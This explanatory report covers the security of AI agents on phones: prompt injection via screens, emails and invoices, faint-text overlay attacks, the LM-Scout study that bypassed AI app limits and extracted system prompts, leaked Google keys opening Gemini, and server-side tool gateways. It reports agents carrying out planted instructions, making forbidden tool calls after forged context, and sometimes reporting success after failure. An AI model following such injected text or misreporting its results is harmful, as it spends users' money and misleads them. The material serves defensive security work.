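# Security of mobile AI agents under unreliable networks, offline use and inconsistent client state

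## What a mobile AI agent is and who can interfere with it

A mobile AI agent is a program on a phone in which an AI model chooses a series of actions and carries them out for the user. It can buy a train ticket, for example, whereas a chatbot can only tell the user when the trains leave. In *Gemini ran my errands on the Pixel 10*, Singh (2026) asked Google's assistant Gemini to compare Uber fares to the airport, add groceries to a basket and repeat an old coffee order. Gemini did this by tapping and scrolling through other companies' apps while Singh watched in a small window. It left the final payment to the user. By late November 2026, Google offered the feature on its Pixel 11 phones, on the Pixel 10 in the United States, India, Japan and the United Kingdom, and on a few Samsung models.

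The client is the app on the user's phone. The server is the set of computers run by the app's maker or its suppliers, which the person holding the phone cannot alter. One of those suppliers is usually a model provider, a company that runs a large AI model and sells access to it over the internet.

### The agent loop

An agent repeats a short cycle, which *Mind the Gap* (Qian, Qian et al., 2026) describes for Android agents as observation, reasoning and action. First the agent captures the current state of the phone, usually as a screenshot and sometimes with a structured list of the buttons and text fields on it. The model then uses this observation, the user's goal and the history of earlier steps to choose the next step. Finally the program carries out that step, for example by tapping at a pair of screen coordinates. In the open-source agents examined in *(A)I Sees What You Don't* (Zhang,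 Xie et al., 2026), the cycle continues until the model reports that the task is complete, an unrecoverable error occurs, or the agent reaches a step limit.

The three parts need not run on the same machine. Some agents keep all of them on the phone; *Building Fully On-Device GUI Agents with Mobile NPUs* (2026) lists several efforts in that direction, including AutoDroid-V2, which uses a small language model on the device. Qian and colleagues find that agents more commonly rely on the cloud. Gemini's screen automation does so. According to Li, in *Gemini screen automation for Android apps has free, AI Pro usage limits*, the app being operated runs in a virtual window on the phone, while Google's servers decide where to scroll, tap and type. *GoClick* (2026) splits the reasoning between a large model in the cloud, which plans the step, and a small model on the phone, which finds the spot on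 the screen to tap. App makers who build an assistant into their own product often route requests through their own server, so the user's words travel from the phone to the maker and then to the model provider, and the reply returns by the same route.

The effect of a lost connection depends on where the agent's parts run. An agent that runs entirely on the phone can continue, but it cannot check information held only on a server. If the reasoning runs in the cloud and the taps happen on the phone, the agent stops partway through its task. If the whole loop runs in the cloud, as it does for Google's separate Gemini Agent, which works in a remote web browser, the agent continues but the user can no longer see what it is doing. Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps* warns that a user who is offline when a scheduled action runs may be unable to stop it.

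### Tools and screens

Agents also differ in how they act. Some call the tools of their own app, while others operate other companies' apps through the same screen a person would use. A tool call is a structured request by the model to run a function, such as sending a message or making a payment. A tool call that changes something in the world is a write. A bank's assistant might have one tool that lists unpaid invoices and another that pays an invoice.

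The difference matters for security because the two kinds of action carry different information. A payment call includes the function, the amount and the payee, so a server can inspect all three before any money moves. A tap carries only a position. Android delivers it to whatever is at those coordinates, and Qian and colleagues point out that the agents do not verify which app receives it. However, an agent that works through the screen needs no cooperation from the app it operates, which is a large part of its appeal. In *The Intelligent OS*, McCullough (2026), Google's head of product for Android developers, presents screen automation as a way to make apps usable by agents without new code.

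Phone makers are now building something between the two. Android's AppFunctions let an app publish functions that an assistant from another company can find and call. *Building for the Intelligence System on Android* (McCullough, 2026) gives the example of the messaging app KakaoTalk, which was testing functions to send messages and start voice calls. On iPhones, apps can open their actions to Siri in a similar way (Digital Trends, *Siri AI is finally here with iOS 27*). Gemini uses a direct connection to an app where one exists and falls back on the screen where it does not. But because AppFunctions run on the phone, a structured call does not guarantee that a server checks it.

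### How a phone differs from a server

An agent on a server runs a single version of its code on machines its maker controls, with a connection that rarely fails. Most of this is no longer true when the agent runs on a phone.

The device belongs to someone other than the agent's developer, and its owner can inspect it for as long as they like. *A Survey* (2025), a review of language models on mobile devices, describes phones as more open to attack than central servers and adds that physical access raises the risk of someone extracting a model's parameters or personal data. Apps from many other developers share the phone's screen and parts of its storage. The phone also loses its connection in lifts, tunnels and crowded stadiums.

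The app does not control its own lifetime. Google's Android Developers page *process lifecycle* explains that the system decides how long an app's process lives and can kill it to free memory. The system kills the app in use only as a last resort, but it may at any time remove an app that the user has left, and it does not promise to run the app's clean-up code first. Since Android 13, an app in that state may get little or no processor time even while its process is alive. iPhones behave similarly. An Apple support engineer, answering a developer in *Apps closed in background without crashlog or hint*, called it normal for the system to suspend an app that moves to the background and to terminate it when memory runs low. This termination produces no crash report because the app has not crashed.

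Old versions of the app also stay in use, because users update when they choose and some never do. The maker can replace the code on its server for everyone at once, but the server may still have to handle requests from a client whose safety checks are two years old.

### The person holding the phone and the other apps on it

Four parties can interfere with a mobile AI agent, and the first is the person holding the phone, who may be a thief or the customer. Suppose a shop's AI assistant can issue refunds once the app reports that the user has photographed the damaged goods. A customer who alters the app on their own phone can make it send that report with no photograph and no damage. They can also take the app apart and read any keys its developer left inside. Neither act involves breaking into a server, and the phone's owner has ample opportunity to try both.

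Another installed app has less power than the owner, but it can interfere with what the agent perceives. Zhang and colleagues wrote seven such attacks and tested them on five open-source agent frameworks, and every framework was vulnerable to at least six. In one attack, a malicious app draws a transparent layer over the whole screen, containing text at 3 per cent opacity. People cannot make out text that faint under normal viewing conditions, but a screenshot records it and the model reads it as part of the screen. This attack needs Android's permission to draw over other apps, but another of the seven needs no permission.

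These results apply most directly to research software. Zhang and colleagues tested an agent that ran on a computer and controlled the phone through Android's debugging interface, which is meant for developers. They did not test the assistants that phone makers build into their systems. The faint-text attack may apply more widely, however, because any agent that reads raw screenshots receives details that its user cannot see.

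### What encryption stops on the network, and what it does not

The network is the oldest of the four concerns, and the usual starting point is the threat model that Rescorla and Korver (2003) wrote for designers of internet protocols in *RFC 3552 Security Considerations Guidelines*. The model assumes that the attacker has nearly complete control of the channel and can read, remove, change or inject any packet, but that the devices at either end have not been compromised. Arkko and Farrell (2020), in *RFC 3552 additions*, quote that passage and doubt that a model confined to the channel still fits reality. Such a model clearly does not fit a phone whose owner is hostile.

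Apps have a good defence against attacks on the channel itself. They protect their traffic with TLS, the protocol that also secures web pages, currently specified in the IETF's *RFC 9846* (2026). Once a client has confirmed that it is talking to the right server and set up the connection, only the two endpoints can see the data, and nobody can change it along the way without detection. Both properties should hold even against an attacker who controls the whole network.

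TLS does not guarantee that data will arrive. It requires a reliable, in-order stream from the layer beneath it, and when that stream stops, TLS has nothing to deliver. It also does not hide the length of messages. For example, the dishonest owner of a café Wi-Fi hotspot cannot read a payment request, change the payee or forge a reply confirming the payment. But the owner can delay the traffic for a minute, discard it, or cut the connection at a chosen moment, and the size and timing of messages may help the owner choose that moment.

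*Injecting Falsehoods* (Fastowski, Prenkaj and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when someone alters a question on its way to a language model. The simplest attack, which appended an instruction to respond with a wrong answer, succeeded in up to about 85 per cent of cases. TLS between phone and server prevents the café owner from altering questions this way. But Fastowski and colleagues note that tampering is still possible before the data enters the encrypted channel or after it leaves. For a mobile agent, that could happen on the phone or at any intermediate service that decrypts the request before passing it to the model provider.

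### Content the agent reads

The fourth source of interference is prompt injection, which is text placed where the agent will read it to make the agent follow an attacker's instructions. It requires no access to the phone or the network. The text can be in an email, a product page, a calendar invitation or a document, and Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* tells users that the agent may see such text even when it is hidden from them. Google's examples of the possible damage include an order placed without confirmation and a changed delivery address. The attack works because the model receives the user's request and the attacker's text through the same input and cannot reliably tell whose instructions to follow. *Mobile Probe* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) accordingly models the attacker as an ordinary app developer or publisher with no special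 privileges.

*MobileWorldSafety* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this works on emulated phones, using 142 tasks in 13 real Android apps. In each task the user's request is harmless, but the agent encounters the attacker's instruction along the way in a message, a web page, a social post, a stored file such as an invoice, or the output of an external tool. A program checks the final state of the phone, for example whether an email went to the attacker's address, and a language model judges the ambiguous runs. On 76 such runs, its verdict matched that of human reviewers 92.1 per cent of the time.

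When the six agents reached the attacker's planted text, they carried out its instruction at least in part between 40.4 and 66.9 per cent of the time, depending on the agent. The lowest rate makes MAI-UI-8B, a small model specialised in operating screens, look safer than it is, because it did not reach the planted text in 53 of the 142 tasks. Gemini 3 Pro, which had the highest rate, missed the text in only 12. Instructions inside tool outputs worked least often for every agent, which is mildly encouraging for agents that call tools, but only a minority of the tasks tested tool outputs.

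Chen and colleagues also added a warning to the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, telling it to distrust what it found in the environment. For Alibaba's model Qwen3.5, the attack rate fell from 51.6 to 37.0 per cent, but the share of tasks completed safely hardly changed, from 46.8 to 47.2 per cent. Much of the drop in the attack rate came from runs in which the agent resisted the attack but failed to do its task. The number of such runs rose from 2 to 20.

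These rates may be too high or too low for a product on sale today. They may be too high because the models date from 2025 and early 2026, and because the agents, unlike Gemini's screen automation, did not require the user to approve payments. They may be too low because Chen and colleagues left out pop-ups, notifications and overlays. Jin and colleagues add that tests with text planted at a fixed place can understate the danger, because an agent that takes another route never encounters the attack and is counted as safe. MobileWorldSafety excludes such runs from its percentages, but this cannot show what those agents would have done if they had encountered the attack.

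### The same failure by accident and on purpose

Someone has to write a prompt injection, but most of the other conditions in this section can arise by accident or be caused by an attacker. Qian and colleagues describe an agent that is about to tap a button to send a message when a phone call comes in, and the tap answers the call. A hostile app can cause the same kind of mistake by bringing a different app to the front while the agent is still thinking. A connection can drop because the user enters a tunnel or because the owner of a café hotspot cuts it. A user may run an old version of an app because they neglected to update it or because its checks are weaker.

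Accidental and deliberate interference often look identical from inside the app, so a design that handles accidents also gives some protection against attacks. That protection is incomplete because accidents happen at random, while an attacker can wait for the most damaging moment. A fault that affects one payment in ten thousand by chance may therefore affect every payment that somebody has a reason to disrupt.

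The running example is a user on a train with an assistant app that can read invoices and pay them through a tool on the app maker's server. The user receives an invoice for 120 euros and asks the assistant to pay it. The agent reads the invoice, the model chooses the payment tool, and the phone sends the request. Just afterwards, the train enters a tunnel and the phone loses its signal.

The phone receives no reply. The money may already have moved if the request reached the server, but the invoice is unpaid if the request was still on its way. The phone shows the same waiting screen in both cases. The user opens another app, and the system suspends the assistant. If memory runs short, the system ends the process, and the app loses anything about the payment that it had not yet saved.

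## Why API keys and other secrets should not ship inside the app

The invoice assistant on the train needs a model provider to accept its request to run the model and a payment service to accept its request to move the 120 euros. Both companies usually recognise the app's maker by an API key, a long string of characters that the maker's software attaches to each request. The maker can write this key into the app, so that the phone contacts both companies directly, or keep it on a server that the phone contacts first. Writing it into the app is quicker and saves the cost of running a server, and many makers have done it.

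### Secrets and identifiers

A secret is a value, such as an API key, that gives power to anyone who holds it. The provider checks only whether the key is valid, not who is sending it, so a copy works as well as the original. Google tells developers to treat a key for its Gemini models like a password, because anyone who obtains it can use up the project's quota, run up its bill and reach private resources. An identifier only names something. For example, an Android app's package name appears in the public address of its store page, and copying it gives nobody any power over the app.

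Counts of leaked secrets often don't reflect this difference. TechRadar's *Shock report claims Android apps have leaked over 730TB of user data* reports that researchers found at least one hard-coded secret (one written into the program itself) in 72 per cent of the Android AI apps they analysed. But more than 81 per cent of the 197,092 "secrets" related to Google Cloud, and that group included project identifiers.

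In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) searched about 10 million websites for keys and checked with the provider whether each one worked. They found 1,037 strings in the format of an OpenAI key, of which 181 worked. The owners of most of the others had already cancelled or replaced them. A search by format alone would have overstated the number of live OpenAI keys nearly sixfold.

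### The argument for keeping keys on a server

The case against putting a secret in the app rests on three premises:

1. Anyone who has the app file can take it apart and read what is inside.
2. If the app can use a value, the person holding the phone can use it too.
3. If every copy of the app carries the same key, the maker cannot withdraw it from one abuser without cutting off every user.

It follows that a shared key belongs on a server if it gives more power than the maker would hand to any stranger.

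Anyone can download an Android app's file and use free tools to turn it back into readable code. CloudSEK, a security company that scans mobile apps, says finding a key this way takes minimal technical skill. The studies in this section cover Android apps and websites, so they do not show how often iPhone apps carry keys.

The phone's owner can extract the key even if the app's developer hides it well, because the app has to send the key to the provider with each request. TLS hides that request from whoever runs a café hotspot, but the phone's owner controls one end of the encrypted connection and can read the request there.

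The third premise is that cancelling a stolen key also cuts off customers, because their requests carry the same key as the thief's. Customers with an old version of the app then have no service until they update, which gives the maker a reason to leave a leaked key active. Demir and colleagues found that keys exposed on websites had been there for 12 months on average. After the researchers wrote to the owners, about half of the keys disappeared within two weeks. An app's maker cannot remove a key this way from copies already on people's phones.

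The argument also assumes that the app needs such a key and that all its users share one. According to some of the objections below, one of these assumptions is false.

### How researchers got past the limits of AI apps on Android

In *LM-Scout*, Ibrahim, Tuncay and colleagues (2025) tested whether an outsider could use an app's language model without restriction and at the developer's expense. They first manually examined 181 Android apps that included a language model. They installed the apps on a phone they fully controlled, recorded the traffic and decompiled the apps. Then they tried to bypass every limit the developers had set. These limits capped the number or length of questions, restricted the topics, blocked harmful answers or protected the developer's instructions to the model.

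The researchers got past at least one limit in 127 of the 181 apps, or 70 per cent. This figure covers much more than leaked keys, including, for instance, apps whose chatbot they talked into answering off-topic questions. Only 11 of the apps exposed the credentials they used to reach an outside model provider.

The detailed results suggest that limits should be checked on the server. Of the 68 apps that limited the length of a question, 63 enforced the limit only in the on-screen text box, and the researchers bypassed it by sending their questions straight to the server. The other five apps checked the length on the server, and the attack failed. Thirteen apps sent the maximum reply length with each request, and the researchers could raise it in all thirteen. Six apps showed free users part of an answer and charged for the rest, but all six had already sent the full answer to the phone.

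Moving the developer's instructions to a server helped less. Ibrahim and colleagues extracted the instructions from 22 of the 24 apps that added them on the phone, and the other two ran their model on the phone. When the server added the instructions, the researchers still extracted them in 34 of 58 cases by asking the model cleverly worded questions.

They then built a tool, also called LM-Scout, to repeat the attack automatically on 2,950 apps from Google's Play Store. The tool first searches an app's code for the web addresses of known model providers and for strings in the format of their keys. If it finds nothing usable, a language model taps through the app's welcome screens and advertisements, finds the chat box and asks for the capitals of three countries, because the answer is easy to spot in the recorded traffic. The tool then writes a script that sends the same question to the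 app's model without using the app. An attack counts as successful only if the script gets the capitals back.

LM-Scout succeeded against 120 apps, about 4 per cent of the total. The number of vulnerable apps is certainly higher, because the tool usually failed before reaching the chat screen. When the researchers did that step by hand for 40 apps, LM-Scout completed the attack on 18. It also ran on GPT-3 and GPT-4, so an attacker with a current model would probably get further. However, the study dates from 2025, and some developers have since fixed their apps.

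Of the attack scripts, 65 used hard-coded keys. Another 13 used keys that the code search had missed but that appeared in the traffic when the app ran. Most of the remaining scripts needed no provider key. In these cases the app's maker ran a server that gave any new user a temporary token for a few free questions, and the script requested another token when those ran out.

Ibrahim and colleagues blame much of this on the materials that developers received. All 22 keyboard apps in the sample that used the Tappa kit were vulnerable. Tappa's sample code put the API key in the app, and the same key opened several services, so developers may not have realised that it also gave access to a language model. Anthropic offered a kit for Java but not for Android, and told developers in its documentation to write the key into their code, which can be acceptable on a server but is unsafe in an app. Android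 developers who followed the Java example copied the flaw, and LM-Scout exploited two such apps.

The researchers notified the developers, and 16 apps later improved their security. Many developers did not reply or thought the problem was minor. One developer who had overlooked the warning for months wrote back after an attack cost them money.

### How Google's public keys came to open Gemini

Some developers who published a key were following the provider's instructions. For more than a decade, Google used the same API key format, starting with AIza, for Maps, its app-development service Firebase and many other products. Google told developers to paste their Maps key into the code of their web pages, and stated in Firebase's security checklist that Firebase API keys were not secret. Google then launched the Gemini API, which accepted keys in the same format.

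Leon's *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules* describes how a published API key can later become a security risk. A developer creates a key for Maps and publishes it. Three years later, a colleague turns on Gemini in the same Google Cloud project to build an internal prototype. The Maps key now also gives access to Gemini, unless somebody has restricted it to particular services. Anyone who has copied the key can read files that the project has uploaded to Gemini and run the model at the project's expense. Google sent no warning, and new keys were unrestricted by default.

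Leon's employer at the time, the security company Truffle Security, searched an archive of public web pages from November 2025 and found 2,863 live Google keys that gave access to Gemini. One was on the public website of a Google product and had been there since at least February 2023, before the Gemini API existed. When Truffle Security reported the problem in November 2025, Google first replied that the behaviour was intended. A week later, after seeing examples from its own websites, Google reclassified the report as a bug.

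In April 2026 CloudSEK extracted Google API keys from the 10,000 most-installed Android apps and tested each key against Gemini. It found 32 live keys in 22 apps, which together had more than 500 million installs. The key in ELSA Speak, an app for learning English, returned a list of audio files that were probably recordings of users' speech. The other 31 keys opened empty file stores, but an attacker could still have used them to run up charges.

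*Hundreds of Thousands of Mobile Apps May Now Be Exposing AI Access*, from a third security company, Quokka, reports that 39.5 per cent of 250,000 Android apps contained a Google key, with more than 35,000 different keys in total. That is about 99,000 apps, fewer than the title suggests, and Quokka did not report how many of the keys gave access to Gemini. ThaiCERT's *Hardcoded Google API Keys in Android Apps Expose Gemini AI Access* (2026) nevertheless describes Quokka's 35,000 keys as similar to CloudSEK's 32. CloudSEK counted keys in popular apps that were already dangerous, whereas Quokka's count includes keys that could become dangerous if someone turned on Gemini in the wrong project.

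Google has since closed most of the gap. In December 2025 it began blocking exposed keys from using Gemini. On 7 May 2026 it blocked long-dormant unrestricted keys, and on 19 June, as Google announced, the Gemini API stopped accepting unrestricted keys. New keys from Google's AI Studio are now "auth keys", which belong to a specific service account and by default work only with Gemini. Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026) describes this as a fix for the core flaw.

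Google also planned for Gemini to reject all older keys by September 2026. It is unclear whether this happened on time. Abbi Labs' *Is the Google API key (AIza...) in your frontend safe?* (2026), a guide last updated on 29 November, mentions only the rejection of unrestricted keys. Neither change protects a developer who puts a new Gemini key into an app, because an auth key is also a secret.

The case also shows how costly a leaked shared key can be. CloudSEK retells a developer's account, posted on a public forum, of a bill caused by an old public key. The developer received an alert at 40 dollars and cancelled every key within ten minutes, but the final bill was 15,400 dollars because Google's billing figures lagged by about 30 hours.

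Cancelling a key also takes time to work. In *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, a later study for the security company Aikido, Leon deleted ten Google keys and kept sending requests with them. They kept working for between nearly 8 and nearly 23 minutes. Google's newer Gemini keys stopped working after about a minute. Even a maker willing to cut off every user may therefore not stop the thief at once.

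The Google keys are hard to classify as secret or not secret. A Firebase key was close to a pure identifier, because separate access rules protected the data behind it. A Maps key was less so, because anyone who copied it could use Maps at the owner's expense, and the owner could only limit the damage by restricting where the key worked. Turning on Gemini could make both kinds full secrets, even though the keys themselves did not change.

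Whether a value is a secret depends on what servers currently accept it for, so a developer cannot tell from the string alone. A developer who publishes a key should restrict it to the one service the app needs, and should check every published key before turning on a new service in the same project. A key that has shipped in an app will stay on old phones whatever the developer decides later.

### Attempts to keep the key on the phone

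App makers have good reasons to avoid running a server, since it costs money, adds a step to every request, and can fail. Several techniques are meant to keep the key safely on the phone or remove the need for a key.

Scrambling the app's code makes the key harder to find and stops some attackers. Ibrahim and colleagues did not attempt a full attack on apps whose defences would have taken serious effort to break, including 11 that checked for tampering and 4 with sophisticated scrambling. But the app still has to unscramble the key to send it, so an attacker who knows little about the code can capture the key from live traffic, as LM-Scout did with 13 keys.

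Another partial measure is to keep the key out of the source code and insert it when building the app. CloudSEK recommends this, along with using a server. It protects the key from people who can read the code repository, but the key still ends up in the file that every user downloads. Demir and colleagues found that 62 per cent of the keys exposed in websites' JavaScript appeared only in the compiled files that the sites published.

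A stronger idea is to use the phone's hardware key store, a protected component in modern phones that can create a cryptographic key and sign messages with it without revealing it, even to the app. The phone's holder cannot copy the key out, which challenges the premise that the holder can use whatever the app can use. But most model providers expect to receive the API key itself as text, so an app that keeps its API key in the hardware store has to take it out again for each request. The key also had to reach the phone in some readable form to begin with.

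Even a key that never leaves the hardware can be misused on the phone that contains it. Ibrahim and colleagues found 25 apps that used cryptography to produce a fresh token for each question. For 11 of them, the researchers interrupted the running app and made its own function produce tokens, without working out the method. Those tokens came from ordinary app code, but a hardware key has the same weakness if an altered app can use it to sign. Hardware key storage is still useful because, if each phone creates its own key, a server can recognise that phone and later refuse it without affecting other users.

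Some apps ask users to supply their own API key. This removes the third premise, because each user's key is separate and an abuser can spend only their own money. The first two premises still hold, but they matter much less to the maker when the phone's holder already owns the secret. The risk passes to the user, who may not know that the key can also open private files, and who pays the bill if another program or a thief copies it. This can be a reasonable choice for a tool aimed at programmers, but most people who want help with invoices have no account with a model provider and would not want to manage one.

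Short-lived tokens undermine the third premise in another way, because they expire without the maker having to withdraw them. Google's *Ephemeral tokens* describes the process for its Live API, which handles spoken conversation in real time. The phone signs in to the maker's server, which asks Google for a token and passes it to the phone. The phone then uses the token as if it were an API key. By default, the token can start only one conversation, and the phone has one minute to start it and 30 minutes to send messages in it. The maker can also fix the model and other settings so that the phone cannot change them. xAI's *Ephemeral Tokens* gives similar advice for its voice service.

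Google acknowledges that a user can extract such a token from the app, so the second premise still holds, but the token limits how much a thief gains. The app's maker still needs a server, because the phone has to sign in before it receives the token, and Google warns that a token is only as secure as that sign-in. LM-Scout's attacks on apps that gave tokens to any newcomer show the risk of a weak sign-in. Tokens shorten the delay by letting speech travel directly to the provider, but the messages then bypass the maker's server, which cannot check or limit them.

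A model that runs entirely on the phone needs no provider key, so the assumption behind the argument no longer holds. On a capable enough phone, this solves the problem for tasks such as summarising a note. Firebase (2026) offers Android developers an experimental setting that prefers the phone's own model and switches to the cloud on phones that lack one, but the cloud model again requires a provider key. An agent that takes actions also needs access to other services. The invoice assistant could read the invoice on the phone, but the payment service would still have to accept its request, and the same three premises apply to the key for that service.

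### How a server can hold the key for the app

The usual design sends each request through the maker's own server, which engineers call a proxy. For the invoice assistant, one question from the user would travel as follows:

1. The user signs in, and the server gives the phone a session token that belongs to that user alone. The server may also ask for attestation, a signed statement that the request comes from the genuine app, which the next section discusses.
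2. The phone sends the user's words and the session token. It does not choose the model, the instructions or the maximum length of the reply, and the server ignores any such settings that an altered app adds.
3. The server checks the session, the length of the message and how much this user has already spent. If the user is over the limit, the server refuses.
4. The server adds its instructions to the model, sets the maximum length of the reply, attaches the provider key and forwards the request.
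5. When the reply arrives, the server records its cost against the user and sends back only the part that the user is entitled to see.

Each step addresses a weakness that Ibrahim and colleagues exploited. With this design, the maker can block one abuser by ending one session, and can replace a leaked provider key or change the instructions without waiting for users to update the app. The design makes little difference when a phone has no signal, because the app could not have reached a cloud model directly either.

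App developers can use an existing proxy instead of building their own. Firebase runs one that keeps the Gemini key on its servers and can also store developers' instructions and tool descriptions. In April 2026, Firebase announced that its attestation tokens could be used only once, so an attacker who captures one cannot send it again.

A proxy that holds the key but does not check who is calling protects the key but does not stop strangers from using the model. In one chat app that Ibrahim and colleagues studied, the provider key stayed on a server, and a Google sign-in service issued each user a token for five free questions. The tool LM-Scout got around this limit by requesting new tokens from the same service. It found 42 apps or sign-in systems with flaws of this general kind, 30 of them built by the app makers. Two apps were no longer on the Play Store, but their servers still answered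 questions from anyone who knew the address.

The server also has to keep its keys away from the model. In a *prompt leaking* attack, someone makes a model reveal the instructions its developer gave it. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) found that over 80 per cent of the applications tested on each platform leaked their instructions, and that 1.6 per cent of the leaked instructions contained access secrets. The developer of one popular travel-planning application had put the key for a mapping service in the instructions, so anyone who could make the model reveal them also obtained the key. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) therefore proposes a vault, a separate store that handles an agent's credentials so that the model never reads them. The model can request a route or a payment, and ordinary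 software outside the model supplies the key.

Servers that hold many keys also attract attackers. On 1 June 2024 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and applications, disclosed unauthorised access to secrets its customers had stored with it, and advised them to replace their credentials. A break-in at such a company can expose many app makers at once, while a key taken from an app exposes only that app's maker. But a maker whose keys are on a server can replace them in an afternoon. If the key is inside an app, the maker has to either leave the stolen key working or revoke it and break the features that use it for customers who have not updated.

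For the invoice assistant, the payment key belongs on the server for the same reasons as the model key. Once it is there, the customer can't copy it from the app, but an altered app can still send requests that make the server use it.

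## Why the server has to decide on privileged actions

A server that holds the payment key has to decide for each request whether to use it. The decision matters most for privileged actions, which spend money, disclose private data, change permissions or cannot be undone. Paying the 120-euro invoice is privileged, and so is emailing a user's invoice list to a stranger, even if the assistant uses the same tool to send harmless reminders. Showing users their own invoices is not privileged.

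### Three questions about one request

When a payment request arrives, the server must check whether it comes from the genuine app, whether it comes from the right user, and whether that user may make this payment now. A developer can easily make the mistake of checking only one of these and assuming the others hold.

Attestation by the phone's platform can help identify the genuine app, and signing in identifies the user. Firebase offers a separate product for each purpose. It describes its sign-in service, Authentication, as protecting users and its attestation service, App Check, as protecting the developer. Neither service determines whether the payment is allowed. A thief with an unlocked phone sends requests from the genuine app, and an employee may be properly signed in to it an hour after their employer withdrew their permission to pay invoices.

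Authorisation is the decision whether to allow a particular action. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) describes a related confusion in agent frameworks, where a developer may choose an agent's tools at setup and then let the agent call them with any arguments. An agent given a payment tool to pay a plumber can also use it to pay a thief, so each call needs its own decision.

### Why neither the app nor the model can decide

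The argument for deciding on a server has three premises. One is that whoever holds the phone can alter or bypass the app, including any checks in its code. Ibrahim and colleagues got around limits on question length this way.

Another premise is that prompt injection can steer the model. Moving the model to the cloud does not prevent this, because the model reads the same invoices there.

The server also has to decide because only it has the current facts. A phone that is offline in a tunnel shows the balance it last received. It has no record of later changes, such as another bill emptying the account, the user's partner paying the invoice from a second phone, or the bank withdrawing a permission.

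The first premise rules out letting code on the phone decide on privileged actions, and the second rules out letting the model decide, wherever it runs. The third would rule out the phone even if its owner were honest and its model could not be fooled. Ordinary software on a server therefore has to decide, using rules that neither the user's app nor the model can change.

The evidence for the premise about the model needs the closest scrutiny because better models might make that premise false. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) reports a test of how often models attempted a forbidden tool call after a forged record was put into their context. GPT-4.1-mini attempted it in 99.4 per cent of trials, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-5.1 did so every time, and Claude Haiku 4.5 never did. A separate program, which required a valid signed token for each high-risk call, blocked every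 forbidden attempt. That result follows from the program's design, so the experiment is informative about the models but provides little evidence about the quality of the check.

Haiku's result shows that some models can resist a particular forgery, but a developer who relied on this would have to retest after every model change and for every new forgery. *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) tested three models and found that they could not reliably keep to their permissions even when the instructions listed their allowed tools. A proxy outside the model, which hid forbidden tools and checked each call, reduced unauthorised calls to zero.

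Security guidance for developers also supports checking actions outside the model. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security advice, recommends in *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* that the systems receiving a model's requests check each one against security policies. Google's *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities* tells Android developers not to rely on the model alone to decide whether an action is allowed.

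Some privileged actions do not need a server's decision. If an agent deletes a photo that exists only on the phone, no server holds any facts about it, and the owner could delete it by hand anyway. An altered app is therefore no threat in this case, but an injected instruction still is. The model should still not make the decision, but the app or the phone's operating system can.

### How a tool gateway handles one payment

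A tool gateway is software on the server that every tool call must pass through before it takes effect. For the invoice, the phone sends the gateway the user's session token, the name of the payment tool, the payee, the amount and the invoice number.

The gateway first checks the form of the request. The amount must be a number in a stated currency and the payee must be an account identifier, so neither can be free text. The gateway can then apply rules to each value. *ToolFence* (2026) shows why this is needed with the example of a tool that sends money. If the rules only list the tool as allowed, the model can still fill in any recipient. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), which concerns agents that manage servers, describes a tool that changes how many copies of a program are running. The tool is useful every day, but setting the number to zero switches the program off. The paper's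 gateway therefore sends the agent, user, tool, arguments and session to a policy engine, a separate program that applies written rules and returns a decision.

The gateway next checks the user's rights. The maker's payment key may be able to move any customer's money, but a request should move only the money of the customer who made it. An altered app could name somebody else's account as the source. If the gateway used the key without checking, it would become a "confused deputy", a program that someone with fewer powers tricks into misusing its own. The gateway avoids this by taking the paying account from the signed-in session and ignoring any account the phone names.

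An agent can also have narrower rights than its user. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) describes a design in which the data owner sets the maximum rights and each agent's policy can only reduce them. For example, a company might let an employee pay up to 1,000 euros but limit the employee's assistant to 200.

The gateway then compares the amount with these limits, the current balance and the day's earlier payments, and checks that the invoice is still unpaid. The limits have to come from a source that the model cannot influence. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* applies this rule even to limits that a model drafted in advance, because an injection that corrupts a call could also corrupt the limit on that call. Users should therefore be able to raise their spending limit only through an ordinary settings page that the model cannot operate.

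A payment can pass all these checks and still go to the wrong person. *AgentCap* (2026) adds a check on where each argument came from. The policy's author marks the user's instruction and some of the application's own records as trusted, and emails, documents and other retrieved content as untrusted. A payee's account number that appears only in an email fails the check, but it passes if the user's saved list of suppliers also contains it. The check cannot distinguish a new plumber's first genuine invoice from a forged one, so the gateway has to ask the user. The server has to record the answer itself, because an altered app can report an approval that never happened.

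Finally, the gateway logs the request, the decision and the rule behind it, and sends the decision back to the phone. An altered app can ignore a refusal or display "paid", but the payment still won't go through. The app should show the gateway's decision directly rather than have the model describe it, since models sometimes report success after a failure.

A gateway cannot directly check what the user intends. If an injected instruction makes the agent request a 120-euro payment to a supplier the user has paid before, the request may pass every check, and the payment limits then determine how much the user can lose.

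### Attestation: making the phone trustworthy instead

A developer who has already written careful checks into an app may object to building server-side checks as well. If the server could verify that requests came from the genuine app on an unmodified phone, the app could do the checking. Google and Apple both provide tools that can verify much of this.

On Android, the mechanism is the Play Integrity API. Google's *Make a standard API request* describes a process that works as follows for the invoice:

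1. When the app starts, it contacts Google to prepare for later checks, and Google Play stores some of the information on the phone.
2. When the user asks to pay, the app computes a hash of the payment request. A hash is a short fingerprint of the data, and it changes if anyone changes the payee or the amount.
3. The app gives the hash to Google Play and receives an encrypted, signed token that contains it.
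4. The app sends the payment request and the token to the maker's server.
5. The server sends the token to Google, which decrypts it and returns its verdicts.
6. The server computes the hash of the request it received and compares it with the one in the token.
7. The server decides what to do and tells the app.

Google's *Integrity verdicts* explains that the server learns whether the app matches a version that Google Play distributes, which version it is, and whether the user's account got it from Google Play. The device verdict shows whether the phone is a genuine, certified Android device. On Android 13 and later, this includes proof from the phone's hardware that nobody has unlocked its startup software. This verdict is empty if the phone shows signs of compromise, for example because its owner has rooted it (taken full control of the operating system).

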